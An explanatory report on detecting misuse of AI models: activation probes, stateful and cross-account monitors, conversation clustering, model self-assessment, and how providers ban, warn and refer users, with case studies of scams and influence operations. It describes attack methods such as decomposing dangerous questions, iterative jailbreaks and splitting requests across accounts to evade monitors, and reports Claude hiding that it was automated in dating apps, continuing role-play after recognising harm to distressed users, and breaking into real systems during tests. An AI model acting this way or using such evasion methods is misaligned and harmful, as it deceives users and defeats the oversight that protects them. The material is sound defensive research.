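In November 2026, the company Reflection AI described the Iris Cyber Probe for its language model Beam, which can run commands and use other software tools (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). Anthropic's linear probe smooths its scores with a simple average, while Iris updates a small memory at every token, so each score can also reflect much earlier parts of the session.

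Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on labels for separate chunks of a session, such as one request or one action. This teaches the probe to flag a harmful request and then let a harmless reply through. In a test, it detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model monitoring the text.

The comparison depends on how many false alarms each monitor may raise, so Alfano and colleagues adjusted both to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. They counted whole sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt hours of work. Iris then flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, many of which involved security work that resembles an attack. Of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, Iris flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

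Iris also had an advantage in training, because it learned from about a million labelled chunks from the same sources as the test, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On a different test, of single requests, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and wrongly flagged 2.93%. At low false-alarm rates, the text monitors did better on single requests.

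Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacker's attempts on Beam had succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. For 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, however, at least one successful attack escaped the probe. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not measure how well Iris would withstand an adaptive attacker.

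With 64 users at once, running the probe on its own processor reduced the text Beam produced per second by only 0.6%. This added a fifth processor to the four that ran Beam, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. In both cases, the application held back each token until its score arrived, so users saw no unchecked text.

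### The harms these systems cover

Anthropic's published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the probes from Google and Reflection AI are designed to detect hacking. The closest link to deceptive use is password theft, which is often the aim of phishing and which Iris's training rules always classify as harmful. But Iris was trained mainly on sessions in which a model carries out technical tasks, and a phishing email may contain nothing technical.

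General guard models cover more subjects. Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, sexual content, self-harm, copyright violations and non-violent crimes such as hacking and theft. It has no separate category for scams or impersonation. Its closest category to propaganda is "politically sensitive topics", which covers the deliberate spread of false information about governments, historical events or public figures.

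On the Qwen Team's test of such answers in Chinese, the largest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored an F1 of 90.9 in strict mode but only 70.5 in loose mode. Much of this material evidently falls under "controversial", where the operator decides the verdict. No other developer's guard scored above 46.5, probably in part because those guards were trained on different definitions.

Reading the prompt and answer together helps only if one of them reveals the deception. If a user says a conference is made up and then asks for an invitation to it, an exchange classifier could in principle learn to connect that statement with the invitation.

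Alfano and colleagues write that extending probes to another kind of harm will require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests. A developer can base a chemical weapons policy on the substances and procedures involved, but labelling training emails as deceptive or honest would require facts that are not in the text.

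## How is misuse found that no single conversation shows?

The facts that reveal a deception are sometimes in other conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models at each step of the recruitment process, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. An honest applicant might ask for the same help, so no single request revealed the fraud. The provider had to examine many sequences of requests together to find it.

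A monitor that judges one request or conversation alone is stateless, and a monitor that also uses earlier requests is stateful. If xₜ is the latest request, a stateless monitor computes its verdict from xₜ alone. A stateful monitor computes it from xₜ and a stored state Sₜ₋₁, then updates the state:

verdict = C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁), Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The state can be anything the operator chooses to keep, such as the text of old requests, a summary of them or a running count of warnings.

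The 2025 benchmark gives an idea of how much a stateless check can miss. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues collected dangerous biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse, and had a weaker model break them into smaller questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the smaller ones. A developer could train the model to refuse more of the smaller questions, but many people ask them for ordinary reasons.

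### Stateful detection for image classifiers

Stateful detection began as a defence against attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers usually has to submit thousands of slightly different versions of an image to find one that fools it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search rather than the finished adversarial example.

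Their detector keeps a history of each account's recent images. When a new image x arrives, it finds the 50 most similar images in the history, x₁ to x₅₀, and calculates the average distance to them:

d(x) = (1/50) Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account and the operator closes it. E is a small neural network that turns an image into a list of 256 numbers. A detector that compared pixels directly would be too easy to evade, because a slight rotation changes many pixels but hardly changes what a person sees.

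Chen and colleagues trained E on pairs of images. For a pair that looks alike, a and b, and a pair that does not, p and q, the training loss is

L = ‖E(a) − E(b)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(p) − E(q)‖²).

The first term pulls similar images together, and the second pushes different images apart until they are a distance m apart, beyond which the second term is zero. The operator needs to store only the 256 numbers for each image, which saves space and keeps less private material on file.

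Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. They then ran two standard attacks against it:

| Attack | Average queries needed | Average alarms raised |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |

Both attacks always fooled the classifier eventually, but each set off an alarm about once every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier images before it can raise an alarm, so this is almost as often as its design allows. If every alarm closes an account, an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues therefore count the price of an account as part of the defence, and suggest that operators require a valid credit card or phone number.

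They also tried adaptive attacks that hid the similarity between queries. These attacks set off fewer alarms, but the variants of NES that altered each image before submitting it still set off at least 100 on average. This method cannot detect an attacker who prepares the image on a separate copy of the classifier and submits it only once.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who submitted 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

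Other researchers developed the idea further. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites several of their systems, including PIHA, which compares compact fingerprints of images, and Blacklight (2022), which is designed to scale to large services. Like the original detector, Blacklight treats a new image as suspicious if it is too close to earlier ones.

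### Why similar text is weaker evidence

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method does not transfer directly to language models. An attacker can reword a request freely, so a monitor has to compare meanings, usually with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Write an invitation to our spring conference" and "Draft a letter asking scholars to attend our April meeting" have few words in common, but their embeddings should be close.

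Similarity between requests is also weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier. Hardly anyone but an attacker sends an image classifier thousands of nearly identical pictures, whereas honest chatbot users constantly ask for similar things. Thousands of students may want a cover letter in the same week, for example. A text monitor that finds a group of similar requests therefore also has to assess whether the group is harmful.

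The image detector also compares each query only with the history of one account. An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts leaves little in any one history, so a text monitor needs to search all users' traffic quickly.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that tries to find such misuse while users wait for their answers. It is aimed at people who split a hacking task among several accounts. In a real case from 2025, Anthropic discovered an operation against about thirty targets by combining evidence from separate sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code.

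For each new request, an ordinary stateless monitor first reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A separate model computes an embedding, eₜ. The system then compares eₜ with the centre cⱼ of every existing cluster, where a cluster is a group of earlier requests with similar meanings, and picks the closest:

j* = the j that maximises ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩.

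The angle brackets stand for a product that is larger when two embeddings point in similar directions. If the request's similarity to the closest cluster is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. The system saves the request and its score in the cluster's memory, leaving out duplicates.

Most requests then go ahead. The system calls on a second language model, the cross-context monitor, if the request looks quite suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough weak evidence from different sessions. The evidence is enough when the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold and k earlier requests have each scored above a minimum. The monitor reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

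Suppose k is 3, the minimum score is 0.3 and the total has to exceed 1.2. Three requests from three accounts score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. A stateless monitor that refuses anything above 0.8 would let all of them through. Their total is 1.30, so the next related request goes to the cross-context monitor. (The numbers are invented.)

Brown and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by checking each new request only against the M cluster centres. Comparing it with all N earlier transcripts would take N comparisons, and regrouping all the transcripts for each request would take a number that grows with N². With a million earlier transcripts in 5,000 clusters, their method takes 5,000 comparisons per request instead of a million.

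Brown and colleagues tested stateless and stateful monitors on simulated traffic, with 50 attacks hidden among ordinary conversations, mostly records of coding agents and web chats. They repeated the test five times with new background traffic. Both kinds of monitor used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

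| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 85% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The stateless monitor refused 9.01% to catch as many. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, because only the remaining requests waited for the cross-context monitor.

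Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not show this clearly because the rows for 10 and 100 use different false-positive rates. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and they tolerate fewer false positives. The latest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in its trial, while the lowest rate in the table is about 29 times as high.

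Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They exposed two faults. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks a set of nearby clusters instead of one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so the final version ranks the stored requests by how suspicious they are and passes on only the top few.

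During the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it even after they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off. This suggests that much of the useful evidence was in the other sessions.

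All of these tests concern hacking. The same design could help against a phishing campaign that sends many similar requests, but only if the stateless monitor scores at least some of them as mildly suspicious. In the invented example above, a hundred requests for invitations each score 0.02, so none would meet the minimum of 0.3, however similar they were.

### Clustering conversations afterwards

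An operator who doesn't need an answer within seconds can group all past conversations at regular intervals. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, works this way. A language model describes each conversation under several headings, called facets, and Clio then uses these descriptions to group similar conversations. Clio is meant to let analysts see patterns in how people use a model without reading individual conversations.

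One facet is a safety rating. According to a copy of Clio's instructions on the website wal.sh, the model rates how concerning a conversation is from 1 to 5. A chat about favourite books gets 1, a heated but civil political debate 2, and an explicit threat of violence 5. Some instructions also require the model to leave out proper nouns, presumably to protect users' privacy.

Grouping conversations can reveal a pattern that their individual ratings don't show. Suppose 40 accounts each ask for a few friendly comments about the same think tank, each in the voice of a different person. Every conversation might be rated 1, but an analyst who saw them as a group would have a reason to investigate. Brown and colleagues' monitor would probably let such requests pass, because it acts only on suspicious scores.

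Brown and colleagues consider repeated clustering too slow and expensive for live monitoring, so a tool like Clio can reveal a campaign only after the model has written some of its text. This delay matters less for a propaganda campaign or a romance scam that lasts months than for an attack that is over in an hour. The privacy protection can also make campaigns harder to find, because descriptions that omit names may omit the detail that connects two accounts, such as the name of the invented think tank.

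### Self-assessment by the model

Both kinds of clustering work better with a reliable judgement of each conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now gets this judgement from the model that held the conversation. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the exchange. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

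Self-assessment takes little extra computation because a language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads, in the KV cache. Claude can reuse these results and process only the new instruction and its short reply, while a separate guard model has to read the whole conversation from the beginning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model. The user does not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

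On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so a kind of fraud that both models miss would not lower the 78%.

The same dependence exists in training. According to 凤凰网, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read Anthropic's safety rules and wrote example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to imitate the assessments but not the conversations they were attached to, so that it would not learn from the harmful requests. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, with scores for the format, the verdict, the type and subtype of harm, whether Claude had refused, and how close its priority score came to Mythos Preview's. Claude is therefore likely to inherit any blind spot in Mythos Preview.

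Some results on detecting deceptive use are encouraging. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of financial fraud from the training data, and Claude still caught 80% to 90% or more of the fraud cases in the test. This suggests that it drew on a general understanding of harm rather than a memorised list. Larger models were also much better at the task. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was about 16% for the smallest of four models and 96% for the largest.

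But self-assessment did poorly as a live filter. When Anthropic used it to block requests, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could tell from each refusal that a particular wording had failed, and try another. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no such feedback.

Each assessment covers only one conversation, so the monitor is stateless on its own. Every night, Anthropic groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety staff, which makes the assessments part of a stateful monitor. In September 2026, this led staff to a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for large-scale scams in which the scammer wins the victim's trust before asking for money. The process also found more than 100,000 serious violations from a single business customer, all involving child abuse.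 Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Developers can also use findings of this kind to improve the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that after detection processes flag harmful outputs, staff can adjust the reward model used in training or the standing instructions given to a deployed model.

### Volume, timing, payment and device

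Operators know more about an account than what its user writes. The nightly count of flags measures volume, which phone companies have long used against spam. Registration details can also help, as a reused email address did in one of OpenAI's phishing cases.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists accounts, timing and routing (the path by which a request reaches the service) among the signals that can link requests to one person. It describes these signals as useful but imperfect. A monitor may mistake one person with a phone and a laptop for two users, and so miss an attack split between the devices. It may also mistake colleagues who share an office network for one user, and their honest requests may look like an attack when combined.

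It is hard to say how much each signal helps. Brown and colleagues' monitor uses the text of the conversations, and Sabolić and colleagues assume a defender with no account information, so neither test measures what timing, payment or device data would add. Sun and colleagues give their ideal defender exact labels for every link the service can make, without considering which signal each link came from. Chen and colleagues make an argument about the cost of payment but do not measure how well card details identify a repeat offender.

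The companies have published mostly anecdotal evidence. OpenAI's case reports describe individual successes, but not how often the same kind of clue points to an innocent person. The description of Anthropic's nightly grouping gives no error rate for the accounts it selects. Companies have a reason to keep some details private, since a scammer who knew the daily threshold for flags could stay just below it. But they could still publish the share of selected accounts that turned out to be harmless.

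### Rare misuse and false alarms

When misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, as in the spam example with one harmful message in a thousand. Rarer misuse makes the problem worse. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 780 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000, which is 99,990. The share of flags that are correct is

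780 / (780 + 99,990) ≈ 0.8%,

or about one in 129. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations would take about 8,400 hours.

A second check can reduce the number of flagged conversations. Suppose a more expensive model rereads each one, keeping 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly keeping 1% of the harmless ones. The table also shows the results if it wrongly keeps 20% of the harmless ones because the features that caused the first monitor's errors also cause errors in the second model.

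| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 780 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| With a second check that makes different mistakes | 702 | 1,000 | 41% |
| With a second check that makes similar mistakes | 702 | 19,998 | 3.4% |

With the better second check, staff could read every remaining case in about 142 hours. The benefit depends heavily on whether the two checks make different mistakes, so a second check by a closely related model may help less than it seems. The second check also cannot recover the 220 harmful conversations that the first one missed, and it misses another 78.

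Counting flags by account is another kind of second check. Suppose each account holds 20 conversations, and 50 scammers are responsible for all 1,000 harmful ones. If staff review only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly see all 50 scammers. An honest account has about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more false flags, so staff would also review around 500 of the 499,950 honest accounts. About 9% of the reviewed accounts would belong to scammers, compared with 0.8% of the flagged conversations.

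This calculation assumes that false flags fall on honest users at random, but some honest users will be flagged repeatedly for the same reason, such as a bank employee who studies scam messages all day or a novelist writing about a con artist. The real list would therefore contain more honest users than the calculation suggests, and many of them would come from professions that work against fraud. Anthropic has a partial solution for security testers. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can list the permitted targets in a note added to the assessment instruction, and Claude still flags attacks on anything else.

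Anthropic has used a two-stage search, mainly to examine its own models' behaviour rather than customers' conversations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A simple first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it did not include the relevant transcripts.

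A monitor for a narrowly defined harm can probably work with fewer false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the work of about 50,000 contractors, who produced around 133 million exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifiers would have wrongly flagged about 1.3 million of these exchanges. At 0.05%, the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refused, they would have wrongly flagged about 66,500. A monitor for deception is unlikely to reach such a low rate, because a scammer's request for a friendly message looks like millions of ordinary ones, while a request for help with a biological weapon stands out.

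The systems also differ in what happens after a false alarm. Anthropic's self-assessment only adds a note to a file that perhaps nobody will read, whereas Brown and colleagues' cross-context monitor refuses the request. At its lowest false-positive rate in the table above, 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 147,000 of the 10 million conversations. An operator could reduce the harm by having the monitor start a review instead of refusing, but would then lose the chance to stop an attack in progress.

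### Linking accounts

In the example with 50 scammers, counting by account works because each scammer keeps one account. If they had used a new account for each conversation, no account would have reached three flags. A monitor cannot add up evidence across accounts it cannot link. Clustering by meaning is one way to look for links without knowing who owns the accounts. However, Sabolić and colleagues found that a clustering monitor that stopped nearly all unmodified jailbreak searches failed against attackers who adapted to it.

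Three requests can come from three strangers or from one person with three accounts, and the text may be identical in both cases. Sun and colleagues prove that when it is, no score, embedding or summary computed from the requests can reveal who combines the answers. The operator therefore needs information from outside the requests to link them.

A service could **verify its users' identities** so that a person cannot easily return under a new name. Sun and colleagues' analysis shows when partial identification is enough. If honest users who make sensitive requests mostly return under accounts the service recognises, the operator can treat sensitive requests from unknown accounts more cautiously. If many honest users also arrive under new accounts, a new account no longer helps distinguish attackers from honest users, and stricter treatment falls on both. Allowing repeated attempts helps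 attackers, who can learn from each refusal. Stronger identity checks also exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

If an operator charges for new accounts and closes an account after each alarm, an attacker pays for one account per alarm. At 5 dollars per account, the cheaper of the two image attacks in Chen and colleagues' test would have cost about 1,440 dollars. That may deter someone who needs hundreds of accounts to develop one jailbreak. It is less of an obstacle to a scammer who needs only a few accounts for ordinary-looking requests, since a single victim may lose thousands of dollars. Honest new users also pay the charge, so the operator cannot raise it very far.

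**Longer records.** A monitor can connect today's request with one from last month only if the operator still has a record of the earlier one. This is especially important for slow deceptions such as romance scams, which may develop over months. But keeping records longer also means that old, ambiguous requests can cause false alarms for longer, as Brown and colleagues found in two months of tests.

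Some business customers do not allow the provider to keep their conversations, so until recently Anthropic could only check their requests one by one. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began a public trial of a service that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitors look for patterns across these records, which Anthropic's staff cannot read. When the monitors find something, they create a case file, containing no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team to investigate. This arrangement suits a company whose employee or AI agent is misbehaving, but it presumably offers less protection when the customer itself is running a scam.

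## What happens to users once misuse is suspected?

When a monitor flags an account, staff at the company that provides the model may review the evidence. The company can then warn the user, suspend or close the account, share what it knows with other companies, or go to the police. When misuse is rare, most flags can be false alarms, so acting on them too readily will punish honest users, but hesitating may allow a deception to continue. Companies describe in detail the operations they have stopped, but say much less about the users they have stopped by mistake.

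### Human review

A flag tells staff which conversations to read, but the evidence they need is often outside those conversations, where a classifier that reads only the text cannot find it. In a case OpenAI named "No Bell", a lead from Meta pointed to a ChatGPT account that was writing articles about African politics. News websites in several African countries published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

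Outside leads are fairly common. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. According to the report, two were discovered through tips, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Two more were found through "internal detections" and five through investigations by Anthropic's staff. Those investigations may have begun with an automatic alarm, so the count doesn't show how often monitoring alone found an operation.

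Companies rarely publish how many flags lead to action, but some figures exist for a classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at one company that tested the classifier confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags. At another company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Deception is much harder to define than this kind of abuse, so reviewers of suspected scams probably dismiss a larger share of flags.

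### Warnings and suspensions

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced new warnings for ChatGPT on the same day as the classifier. If a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT interrupts, explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, although specialist support stays available. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

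OpenAI is introducing similar steps for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a company post of October 30, 2026, saying ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens several times.

Neither set of measures covers deceptive use. OpenAI and Anthropic usually responded with bans to the scams and propaganda campaigns they have described. A warning may stop someone who is acting on impulse or doesn't know the rules, but an organised scammer learns from it that the company has noticed something. A 24-hour suspension also does little to stop a group with spare accounts. A warning would do much less harm than a ban to an honest user under suspicion, so the choice depends on how sure the reviewers are of the misuse.

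### Bans and shared indicators

A ban usually covers more than one account. In its weapons development cases, Anthropic says "disrupted" means that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. In several influence cases, it also removed the organisation behind the account.

Anthropic can then give other companies "indicators", which are details that help them find the same people on their own services. These include web addresses, social media names and identifiers in a website's code. Anthropic also uses what it learns to build new automatic detections.

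In a Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse, and the tip led Anthropic to a Claude account. The user was producing political posts in batches of 50 and had told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Some posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic removed the account and found no sign that the campaign had reached real people beyond its own network of fake accounts and local influencers.

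### Referral to the police

In its October post, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The post deals with violence and weapons and does not show whether any of the referrals concerned fraud. Bot Mutiny points out that the post gives no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of accounts suspended or banned. Rijo's main criticism in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) is also the lack of a baseline. Without one, more than 200 referrals could be a sharp increase or a decline. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on referrals in early 2027.

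A different rule applies when the police approach the company first. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). Most scams threaten the victim's savings, so investigators would normally need legal process.

### Seventy news sites and one account

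One influence operation in Anthropic's report ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The operation used a single Claude account to write some of the articles from scratch and rewrite others from real news reports, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

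Anthropic found the Claude account while investigating influence operations about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On September 11, 2025, sites in the network had published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other. Their owner had registered the web addresses within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure, which let investigators connect them to one operator. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, but could not determine who had paid for the articles.

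The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the network was active for at least 11 weeks after the coordinated articles appeared. Anthropic considers this an early intervention because most of the articles had drawn little attention from real readers. It banned the account and the organisation, and published an identifier that links the sites. Anthropic does not say whether the agency returned or switched to another model.

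The timing and the shared hosting exposed the network, and neither would be visible in a conversation with Claude. A monitor could have noticed one account requesting many news articles in the same format, but a legitimate publisher might do that too.

### A network of dating apps

The most extensive deception in the same report involved an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Claude played the characters behind about three quarters of the profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 per person on average.

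The studio told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to avoid requests for photos or video calls. Real people, whom the studio paid per message or call, handled the video calls and followed users on social media, which made the other profiles more believable. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

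Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the studio or linked the accounts. The studio bought access to Claude through resellers in China, which let it switch between accounts. It also varied the code of its apps so that app stores would not recognise them as related, and hid some features while the stores reviewed the apps.

Claude stayed in character in almost all the conversations Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in any single conversation. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared details of the apps with Apple and Google, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Anthropic does not say how long the operation lasted in total or whether the studio returned.

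### A scam that continued after a ban

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes an investment scam that probably originated in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The message the investigator received invited people to join WhatsApp groups with names similar to that of a genuine investment firm. OpenAI does not say whether this message started the investigation.

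Anyone who joined a group would soon see about half a dozen people discussing investments. One played the expert, and the others played investors of varying experience. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate it in a single block. This gave OpenAI evidence, unavailable to targets in the group, that one operation controlled all the speakers.

After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write an excuse to their targets, blaming false reports by a competitor. The WhatsApp ban had left them with their list of targets and working ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI banned those accounts too, but does not say how long the scam had run or whether the scammers returned.

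Large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban and change some of their methods, according to OpenAI. A person in Bangladesh whose software wrote false political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. Another banned operator, who ran a platform that gave biology researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, returned within days.

Some banned users can carry on without returning to the service. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI banned the user's account, but that could hardly stop the wider programme, which used AI models on its own computers, at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake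 accounts.

Banning a user from the model may also leave the most important part of a campaign untouched. OpenAI found that some posts from a Russian network received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. It attributes much of the difference to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, targeted advertisements seem to have mattered most. Social media companies control those accounts and advertisements, so sharing indicators with these companies may do more good than banning the user.

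### Alarms without action

A company can also detect a problem and fail to respond. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued to play its character. Some of these users had told it that they were seriously ill or in acute distress.

The lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI alleges a similar failure, though not one involving deceptive use. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company in California in August 2025, alleging that its systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If the allegation is correct, a more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the failure came after detection.

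More automatic action would reduce this kind of failure, but it would also turn more false alarms into penalties.

### Honest users and appeals

People often show a chatbot a suspicious message to check whether it is a scam. OpenAI sees people using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimates that this happens up to three times as often as people using it to carry out scams. A monitor that reacts to the wording of a scam could therefore flag more potential victims than scammers. A reviewer can usually tell them apart if the user asks "Is this real?", but this is harder if the user asks for a translation of the message.

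A ban on linked accounts can also reach people who have done nothing wrong, if the link is mistaken. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for military drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic had a reason to treat all nine together because they belonged to the same group.

An appeal works best when the user can prove the company wrong. If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification service. A user wrongly suspected of fraud has no similar way to prove honest intent. The Kenyan operator promoted shops and politicians by the same method, so a reviewer who saw only the shop's posts might mistake abuse for honest marketing, or the reverse.

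If a company keeps its detection signals secret from scammers, an honest user who is flagged can only guess which request they need to explain. When OpenAI removes a flagged conversation, as it now does for suspected searches for abuse material, the user may also lose the text they would need to defend themselves.

In a fair process, the company could tell the user which rule they are suspected of breaking and give the appeal to a different reviewer. Companies could also publish how many bans users appeal and how many are overturned, with separate figures for fraud and other kinds of misuse. A low number of successful appeals would not prove that the bans were accurate, since some honest users open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

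### The case for and against keeping records

Many business customers prefer zero data retention, under which the AI provider discards each prompt and answer once it has analysed them. The provider then cannot search for misuse across conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began requiring 30 days of retention in June 2026, with its model Claude Fable 5.

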